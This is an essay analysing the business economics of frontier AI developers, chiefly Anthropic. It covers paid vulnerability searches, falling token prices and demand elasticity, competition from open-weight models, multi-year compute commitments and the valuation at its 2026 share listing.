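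Software companies often don't bear most of the loss from flaws in their products. Suppose an attack through a flaw in a billing program would cost its maker $100,000 in repairs and lost sales, and its customers $5 million. The maker will spend at most $100,000 to prevent $5.1 million of damage. The seller of the search can't charge the customers, who don't know that the flaw exists. Anthropic estimates that for most of the organizations that joined Glasswing in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Very few of those people will ever pay for a search.

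Laws can move some of this cost back to software makers. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that reporting duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began on September 11, 2026. Makers that must tell the authorities which flaws attackers are using have more reason to find flaws before attackers do.

Open-source software usually has no buyer. Thousands of companies may depend on a library that two volunteers maintain, and each company can wait for another to pay for its security. Anthropic has paid for part of the work, with $4 million in donations and $35 million in credits. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner that sends maintainers reports and proposed fixes. Maintainers still have to spend time on these reports, and several had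 already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because a serious one takes two weeks to patch on average. The Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, argues that AI developers should do more because their models find flaws faster than anyone can sort through them.

Anthropic gains publicity, a testing ground and goodwill from this work, but no direct revenue. It also turns away some willing buyers because it sells the full model only to vetted organizations. If rivals release models of similar ability, which Anthropic said in June would happen within 6 to 12 months, attackers will have them too. Software companies will then have more reason to search their own code and more sellers to choose from.

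### How many searches would repay a model

Suppose a buyer pays $20,000 for a search and serving it costs half of that. Each search leaves $10,000 toward development, so recovering every $1 billion of development cost takes 100,000 searches. That total changes a lot with the price and the margin.

| Price of a search | Serving margin | Left after serving | Searches per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
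| $20,000 | 50% | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| $20,000 | 75% | $15,000 | About 67,000 |
| $6,400 | 50% | $3,200 | About 313,000 |
| $588 | 50% | $294 | About 3.4 million |

The third row is Anthropic's $20,000 scaled down to Mythos 5.2's prices, assuming the original figure was at Mythos Preview's prices. The last row uses Tenable's average cost per run.

If the roughly 200 Glasswing members of June 2026 were the only buyers, each would have to order 500 searches at $20,000 each and spend $10 million. Only about 250 of Anthropic's customers spent more than that on all its products in the year to September. The 100,000 searches would bring in $2 billion, more than the whole bug bounty market was estimated to be worth in 2024. If a better model replaced the current model after four months, as happened with GPT-5, sales would have to run at $6 billion a year.

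Bug-finding alone is therefore very unlikely to pay for a frontier model, but it doesn't have to, because all of Anthropic's products share the cost of development. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find flaws, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, Anthropic would have spent most of the money anyway. The bug-finding product only has to cover the extra costs it creates, such as vetting customers, building the scanner and paying outside reviewers. If those came to $30 million, 3,000 searches would cover them.

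Some costs are hard to assign even on this view. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale and did not release a model of the same class, Fable 5, until June 9, with safeguards that blocked much security work. The invented company in the first section made $120 million a month from a model after serving costs, including $5 million from a bug-finding tool. A two-month delay would cost that company $240 million, as much as the tool brings in over four years. Anthropic may have lost much less, since it was short of computing and could sell what it had through other models. Within days of the June release, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, presumably because of the same security abilities. Anthropic has since restored access.

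The ability to find bugs also makes the coding tools worth more. If a million programmers each spent an extra $50 a month on tokens to check new code, that would bring in $600 million a year, as much as 30,000 searches at $20,000 each. This demand would continue after the old flaws had been found, because programmers keep writing new code. Anthropic bills its security scans as ordinary token use, so outsiders won't be able to separate any such revenue from the rest of what customers spend on Claude.

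## How far competition pushes prices down

Companies can now buy the abilities of last year's best model for a small fraction of last year's price, but they may pay more for the best model on sale than they did a year ago. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for its best generally available model in November 2025 and $8 a year later. Developers have to recover their costs while prices for everything behind the frontier fall steeply.

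### The price of a fixed level of ability

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the price of a given level of ability falls by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They used five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, and looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. They measured cost per question rather than per token, so a model that needs fewer tokens to reach the same score counts as cheaper.

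In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, a more than 700-fold drop. AI companies' losses may fund part of the decline, but a subsidy covering half the cost could explain only a twofold drop.

Prices fall fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given score. Two years later, they fall by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that sellers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before rivals catch up. At the faster rate, a model that had to match the price of its cheapest equivalent would sell for 24% of its launch price after four months.

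Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which compared token prices on six tests, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the score to be matched, and was 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on science questions. The fiftyfold figure Dubach uses falls within that range.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much smaller decline of about 40% a year, or less than twofold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a single ability score for each model, estimated from public tests, to measure monthly changes in the price of a given level of ability. The index covers both cheap and expensive models, whereas Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest model that reaches each score. The index also measures price per token, so it misses any savings from models that use fewer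 tokens.

Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, and cheap new models went on sale in both months. Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, but it covers only list prices, so larger private discounts could have hidden a decline. Zhu also tested whether the price of a completed task had fallen and could not establish that it had, but the token counts used in that test all come from the summer of 2026.

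The savings come with new models, so they do little to reduce the cost of running an old one. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecasts that serving a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) will cost over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, or about 37% less each year if the decline is steady. Suppose a developer sells $100 worth of tokens that cost $25 to serve, and keeps selling the same model against up-to-date competition. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same tokens would sell for $42.50 after four months and, at Gartner's rate, cost $21.50 to serve. The surplus would drop from $75 to $21, so the developer would lose most of its margin within one GPT-5 lifetime.

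### What the best models cost

Developers mostly avoid that squeeze by replacing the model. The table gives launch prices per million input tokens for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main generally available models. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on each of its models listed.

| Model | On sale from | Input price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 |
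| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Spring 2026 | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | $4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 |

Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line by two-thirds in November 2025 and then kept it at $5 for several better versions. OpenAI almost tripled the price of its main model between December and April. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus 4.8. Fable 5's input price was also twice that of GPT-5.5, according to Finout, which sells tools for tracking cloud spending. Amodei's 2025 prediction that the best model's price would stay about the same has roughly held, though prices have moved by a factor of two or three.

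Customers' costs can also rise while list prices stay the same. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and Finout found that this raised costs by up to 35% for customers moving from Opus 4.6. The list price was still $5, but a customer whose text turned into 35% more tokens was in effect paying $6.75 for the same amount of text that $5 used to cover.

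Since June, price changes have favored buyers. Forkast reports that Fable 5.1 kept the $10 and $50 rates but cut the price of rereading cached input from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. The bug fix that costs $3.20 on Fable 5.2 would have cost $5.50 on Fable 5 and $4 on Fable 5.1. The cost of that fix fell 42% in five months, and the model also improved.

Some of the pressure on prices came from Anthropic itself. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. AnotherWrapper's *Claude Fable 5 vs Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that Opus 5 cost half as much per token in August, when Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months. If Anthropic had held Opus 5 back to protect Fable 5's higher price, OpenAI would presumably have taken some of Anthropic's customers.

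### How much more customers use when the price falls

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price drops by 1%. If it is above 1, a price cut increases revenue, because the extra use more than makes up for the lower price. If it is below 1, revenue falls.

To repay development costs, a company needs to maximize the surplus left after serving costs, rather than revenue. A small price cut increases that surplus only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than 1 ÷ m, where m is the serving margin. The threshold is 1.3 at a 77% margin and 2 at a 50% margin. The table shows the effect of a 1% price cut by a seller with $100 million of revenue and $23 million of serving costs.

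| Elasticity | Change in revenue | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −$940,000 | −$950,000 |
| 1.05 | +$40,000 | −$200,000 |
| 2 | +$980,000 | +$520,000 |

Two of these elasticities are close to published estimates. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, compares the cost and use of all the models sold there and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. If customers reacted this weakly to a price cut, no seller would want to make one.

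The analysis probably doesn't show how customers would respond if one model's price rose, because it compares different models, and the expensive ones are generally better. Suppose a strong model at $5 per million tokens and a weak one at 50 cents each sell a billion tokens a week. Customers would appear to ignore price. But if the strong model went up to $6 while an equally good rival stayed at $5, it might lose nearly all its sales. One very cheap model on OpenRouter, Qwen 2 7B, costs about 5 cents per million tokens and has few users, presumably because it isn't good enough for most jobs.

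*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, uses usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It gives a preliminary short-run elasticity just above 1. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026), which studies how much of AI's value the developers keep, relies on the same estimates. With an elasticity near 1, price cuts leave revenue roughly unchanged but reduce the surplus, as the middle row shows.

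Short-run elasticity leaves out demand from products that developers build later because tokens have become cheap. Gartner expects this later demand to be very large, since agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. It also expects providers to keep part of the savings from cheaper serving. If Gartner is right, long-run elasticity is higher than short-run elasticity, and price cuts that look unprofitable over a quarter may pay off over a couple of years. The model whose price was cut will be gone by then, so its successors would benefit.

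### What growth has to make up for

Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, the same use would have brought in about $17.6 billion instead of $17 billion, so the average price fell by about 3.4%.

After a cut of that size, customers had to use only 3.5% more to keep revenue level, and about 4.6% more to keep the surplus level at a 77% serving margin. Usage rose by about 52%, measured at the old prices. With an elasticity near 1, the lower prices would account for only three or four points of that increase. New customers, better models and the spread of agents must explain the rest.

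Larger cuts would be much harder to absorb. Anthropic reduced the list prices of Opus and Fable by 20% in the autumn. If all its prices had fallen 20% in the third quarter and use had still grown 52%, revenue would have risen 22% instead of 47%. Keeping the surplus unchanged would have taken 35% more use, unless serving costs also fell.

If customers had kept using models of the same ability and paid the market price for them, the average price would have dropped 47% in the quarter. Use would have had to rise 89% to keep revenue level, so the 52% increase would have left revenue down by about a fifth. Anthropic avoided this because its customers kept moving to better models that sold at roughly the old prices. Its revenue therefore depends heavily on whether customers want the next improvement.

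### How readily buyers switch

A single seller usually faces a higher elasticity than the whole market does, because its price cut also attracts customers from rivals. How much higher depends on how easily those customers can switch.

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses OpenRouter's public rankings, which record how many tokens each model processes and which applications use it most. Developers there can reach hundreds of models through one connection and name a backup for when their first choice is unavailable. Fradkin found that new models gain users quickly and level off within weeks. Some releases mainly took usage from competing models, while others mostly brought in new usage. Many applications used several models at once.

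Existing models kept some of their usage when a better one appeared, which suggests that developers see them as suited to different jobs. The rankings cover only the top 20 applications for each model that agree to appear. OpenRouter is also about the easiest place in the market to change models, so a bank that has spent months approving one supplier will surely move more slowly. Business customers can still shift a lot of spending quickly. Anthropic had fewer business customers than OpenAI until April 2026, when it moved ahead in figures from the payments company Ramp, cited by Axios.

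OpenAI has competed hard on price since then, with API price cuts that Sacra calls aggressive. In one week of August, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens, while Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth. A ranking by tokens favors cheap models, so Anthropic could still have earned more from its smaller share.

### Open-weight models as a ceiling

Open-weight models limit what vendors can charge for closed models, and the limit tightens as open models catch up. In testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3 from Z.ai as the strongest open model for cybersecurity, where the lag is about the same. The vendor of a closed model therefore has about half a year before anyone can host an equivalent.

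Hosting prices are already very low. The OpenRouter figures that Nicolas reports imply that the average price of a million tokens fell from about 28 cents in January 2026 to 8 cents in October for open models, and from about $1.21 to 52 cents for closed models. These averages include many small models, so they don't show what it costs to host the best open ones. Sacra puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, and a model that large can't be very cheap to run.

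American companies have begun to use Chinese open-weight models in their products. In April 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China opened an investigation with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). A July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), acknowledges that such models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customization.

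The chairmen's report of November 20 found that startups and large companies alike were adopting the models for these reasons, according to the news site The Record. The report calls this a security risk, warns that removing the models later would take years, and recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Three well-known companies are too few to show how common the practice is. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models that developers have adapted from Alibaba's Qwen family, but many of those may have hardly any users.

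A ban would let sellers charge government contractors more, because the contractors would lose their cheapest alternative. The effect might not last, because American companies also give models away. In October, Meta published the files of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". A buyer that has tested one can use it to demand a discount from Anthropic without ever installing it. The discounts Anthropic reported would include these, but the company doesn't say how much of the $600 million came from them.

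Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they look, because frontier developers are also making any given level of ability cheaper. OpenAI can keep a customer who might switch to an open model by offering a cheaper model like Luna. But if Luna has to sell at close to hosting prices, OpenAI will earn much less from that customer to put toward repaying its development costs.

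### Why some buyers still pay more

For difficult work, the price of tokens is often a minor part of the cost. PitchBook (2026) calculates the cost of a completed task as the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed. Its typical agent task uses 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens, which cost 96 cents on Fable 5.2. By this formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three attempts costs 72 cents per task, so it is cheaper, although PitchBook says it is not. PitchBook is right that the formula understates the cost of cheap models, since a model that misreads a task will often misread it again.

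The stronger argument is the cost of people's time. If a programmer who costs $100 an hour spends one minute spotting each of the two failed attempts, that adds $3.33 in labor, far more than the 24 cents saved on tokens.

By the same reasoning, a better open model can quickly lower the most a frontier developer can charge. Suppose an open model does a job for 50 cents and fails 20% of the time, a frontier model fails 5% of the time, and each failure costs $25 of a programmer's time to fix. Failures then cost an average of $5 per job with the open model and $1.25 with the frontier model, so the frontier developer can charge up to $4.25. If the next open model also costs 50 cents but fails only 10% of the time, that limit drops to $1.75, and a $3.20 bug fix from the frontier model is no longer worth buying.

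This limit doesn't apply when the cheaper model can't do the work at all. Bhat (2026), writing for a company that sells AI tools, makes this point in *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* about jobs that Fable 5 can finish and Opus 4.8 can't. *State of AI* likewise concludes that closed models keep their pricing power where mistakes are expensive, while open models get the work of buyers who care most about price. Anthropic's results fit this view. In June it launched a model at twice its predecessor's price, and its revenue still grew 47% in the following quarter.

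New software is making it easier to pay the premium only when a job needs it. According to Patience, Google's Gemini agent picks a model for each job based on quality and cost, and for now it chooses between Gemini and Claude. Microsoft has released a small model that directs requests to other models. If a company spends $320 on 100 jobs with a frontier model, then uses such a model to send the 70 easiest to one that costs 50 cents a job, its bill falls to $131 and the frontier developer's revenue falls to $96. To get back to $320, the developer would have to charge about $10.70 for each of the 30 remaining jobs, which buyers might accept as long as no other model could do them.

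## Whether revenue can keep up with contracts for computing power

A software company that starts sending its easy jobs to a cheaper model can cut its Claude bill within weeks. Anthropic can't cut its computing bill nearly as fast, because its contracts run for years and require it to pay for much of the capacity whether or not customers want it.

### Why developers order years ahead

Because builders usually need a signed customer before they can borrow, Anthropic has to order capacity before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that ordering too much is dangerous but that ordering too little can send customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about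 nine times out of ten.

That is more cautious than a simple profit calculation would suggest. Suppose each dollar spent on capacity earns $4.35 if customers use it (a 77% serving margin) and nothing if they don't. Ordering a dollar too little forgoes $3.35 of profit, and ordering a dollar too much loses $1. A company that cared only about its average profit would therefore order enough capacity to meet demand 77% of the time.

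How much computing power Anthropic should order in advance depends on whether it can buy more at short notice. If it can fill a gap by paying 52% more, the premium that would explain its weaker third quarter, each dollar's worth it under-orders costs an extra 52 cents. It should then order enough in advance to cover all demand about 34% of the time and buy the rest late. The caution that this calculation doesn't explain makes sense because the calculation leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. The expensive short-notice computing in the third quarter was therefore partly the result of a sensible policy.

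### What Anthropic owes

In its prospectus, as amended on November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports their timing and the money available to meet them.

| | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| Due after that and before 2031 | $377.7 billion | About $116 billion |
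| Due from 2031, nearly all by 2045 | About $448 billion | About $30 billion |
| **Total commitments** | **$895.4 billion** | |
| Cash, short-term investments and unused credit | $146.6 billion | |
| Future purchases that customers have contracted | $13.8 billion | |

A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion and the first year's bills to $70.7 billion, which changes little.

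The largest bills come between late 2027 and the end of 2030. If Anthropic had no revenue, $146.6 billion would pay for about 20 months of these contracts. That sum includes $14.8 billion of credit, which Anthropic would have to repay.

When Anthropic can record its contracted $13.8 billion as revenue depends on how much customers use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026). Those contracts cover about 20% of the computing costs due in the next year. The rest has to come from customers who can often reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

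Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap between its revenue and its computing commitments by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. A customer that commits to $10 million a year for a 10% discount costs Anthropic $1 million a year in revenue but can't leave when a better model appears. Anthropic would need about five times as much in contracted sales to match the first year's computing bills alone.

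### Contracts it can leave and contracts it can't

Tully counted $630 billion of computing deals in the October prospectus and found that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion (70%) of them. The amended prospectus lists commitments of at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, all owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity (Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so it doesn't owe rent on a late data center until it opens, though it might have to buy expensive capacity elsewhere in the meantime.

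Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much less binding. According to InterCapital, SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in all, and that either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. Anthropic was therefore committed to about $3.75 billion at any time, a twelfth of the maximum.

SpaceX can also cancel the contract. At the full rate, three months of this contract equals 38% of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, and replacing that much capacity in 90 days would be difficult while chips are scarce. A cancellable contract protects Anthropic if demand falls, but does little to protect it if demand is strong and SpaceX finds a buyer who will pay more.

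These terms may no longer cover everything Anthropic buys from SpaceX. Kahn reports that commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX totaled at least $389.9 billion in the October version. Google's share was then $114.5 billion, according to Rijo. If the amounts for Amazon and Microsoft were the same as in November, about $120 billion was for SpaceX, much more than the May contract. Anthropic may have accepted stricter terms for the additional capacity.

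OpenAI has published no comparable schedule. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. That total is more than a year old and mixed firm contracts with looser agreements, so comparing it with Anthropic's $895.4 billion would show very little about which company is more exposed. OpenAI has less room for error, though, because it was still spending about twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

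### How much revenue the next year's bills need

Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. To keep that ratio with $69.8 billion of computing, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027. Revenue would have to grow about 24% a quarter from the third quarter's $17 billion, roughly half the latest rate. Sacra estimates that run-rate revenue was already $80 billion at the end of October.

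The $69.8 billion is not a forecast of the year's computing expense. Anthropic will probably buy more than it has contracted for so far, as it did in the third quarter, which would raise the expense, while late deliveries would lower it. Tully also reports that Anthropic has begun buying chips and other equipment for some data centers instead of renting everything. If it spends $10 billion on chips it expects to use for five years, it pays the full amount upfront but records an expense of about $2 billion a year. The $120 billion is best read as a rough measure of how large the business must become to sustain its third-quarter finances.

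### If revenue grows more slowly

Excluding computing and stock given to staff or charities, Anthropic's costs were about 27 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. The table assumes that this ratio stays constant and that the computing bill is fixed at $69.8 billion, however much customers buy.

| Quarterly revenue growth | Revenue, year to September 2027 | Left after computing | Left after other costs too |
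|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | −$2 billion | −$20 billion |
| 10% | $87 billion | $17 billion | −$7 billion |
| 24% | $120 billion | $50 billion | $18 billion |
| 47% | $195 billion | $125 billion | $73 billion |

In this calculation, Anthropic breaks even at about $96 billion of revenue, which it would reach by growing 14% a quarter. The last row is too optimistic because Anthropic would have to buy much more computing power to serve that many customers.

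*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects Anthropic's revenue for the following year in two ways. Every growth rate it measured from the prospectus gives at least $193 billion, while continuing the third quarter's slowdown gives about $82 billion. At $82 billion, Anthropic would lose about $10 billion before stock-based compensation, a loss it could easily afford for a year.

The later bills are a greater risk, averaging about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. At the third-quarter ratio of bills to revenue, that corresponds to $200 billion of annual revenue. If annual revenue instead stayed at $80 billion from now on, Anthropic would lose about $11 billion in the first year and $58 billion in each year after that, or roughly $200 billion by the end of 2030. Its $146.6 billion of liquidity and the $81.3 billion it raised by listing its shares total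 about $228 billion, barely enough to cover those losses. If annual revenue fell to $64 billion and stayed there, the losses would reach about $250 billion, and the company would run out of money.

This example is harsh in assuming that Anthropic would do nothing about the losses. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, about 27% of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing. Most of its capacity presumably went to research and free users, so it could turn many of those chips over to paying customers or rent them to other companies. But it would have to find those customers, and a slump in demand would probably affect its rivals too, so they would also be trying to rent out spare chips.

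Some suppliers also have reasons to be flexible. InterCapital reports that Amazon agreed in April to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion, while Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon has also provided a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers computing power. A supplier that is also an investor might prefer to renegotiate rather than bankrupt a company it partly owns. It could also lose money on both its shares and its unpaid bills.

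In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, the finance professor Damodaran (2026) treats Anthropic's computing commitments as a default risk and cites a bond rating of BB+, one step below investment grade. Anthropic argues that businesses won't drop Claude once they depend on it. Damodaran replies that this hasn't been fully tested, and that companies might cut their spending on AI agents in bad times. Anthropic's commitments last until 2045, while most of its revenue comes from products that businesses have used for less than two years.

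### What buyers of the shares paid for

On November 18, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The $81.3 billion sale was the largest initial public offering in history, and the shares opened the next day at $111.50 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, even though worries about AI pushed American share indexes to seven-month lows that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The October prospectus also allowed existing shareholders to sell, so some of the money may have gone to them, and $228 billion is therefore an upper estimate of Anthropic's funds.

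Share buyers were paying mostly for revenue that Anthropic hasn't earned yet. Before the listing, bankers and investors valued the company on its projected 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, as Wang (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*. If Anthropic earns $20 billion in the last quarter of 2026, in line with its October run rate, its revenue for the year will be about $53 billion. That revenue would have to almost double in each of the next two years to reach the 2028 forecast.

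Investors also need margins to rise. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that large technology companies in the Nasdaq 100 index traded at about 34 times past-year profit and 25 times expected profit. At those ratios, a value of $1.5 trillion requires a yearly profit of $44 billion to $60 billion, or 23% to 31% of $195 billion in revenue. Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter was 15%, before taxes and stock-based pay.

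Estimates of what the company is worth vary enormously:

- Damodaran valued it at $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the listing price. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), he assumed about $1 trillion of revenue in 2036, with a worst case of $200 billion and a best case of $1.5 trillion.
- PitchBook calculated in June that even a value of $965 billion required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and gross margins of 40% to 50%.
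- The research firm New Constructs argued that a $2 trillion Anthropic would need profits twice Nvidia's by 2035, and that the company might be worth only $144 billion (Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*).

Revenue on the scale PitchBook describes would easily cover the contracts Anthropic has already signed, but it would also require many new ones. At the third-quarter ratio, $345 billion of revenue needs about $200 billion of computing a year, compared with the $116 billion a year now on order. Shareholders are also betting, then, that Anthropic can keep signing larger contracts without misjudging demand. In the failure scenario ION Analytics describes, business customers move to cheaper models, Anthropic has to fight a price war with Google and OpenAI over those who remain, and the 2028 projection becomes unreachable.

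### The record of revenue forecasts

The best argument for the optimists is that people who doubted AI revenue have usually been wrong. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of run-rate revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

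These underestimates are good evidence against dismissing the 2028 projection because it sounds too large, but weaker evidence that it is right. Many forecasters made the same mistake at once, apparently because they didn't expect coding agents to sell so well so soon, so their errors don't count as dozens of independent tests. Some of the growth they missed, such as the first spread of coding agents through large companies, also can't be repeated.

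Investors have also raised their expectations, some perhaps too far. In August, R&D World relayed a report that Anthropic's investors were assuming a run rate of $120 billion by the end of 2026. Sacra estimates that the run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, so it would have to grow another 50% in two months to reach that level. Anthropic could far exceed the superforecasters' old predictions and still fall short of what its investors expected.

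A forecaster who expected $90 billion in December and saw $100 billion in July was wrong by a little over five months. An error of that size in the other direction is expensive for a company with computing bills due on fixed dates. If Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $200 billion six months later than planned, and averaged $150 billion a year in the meantime, the company would collect $25 billion less than expected while its computing bills stayed the same.
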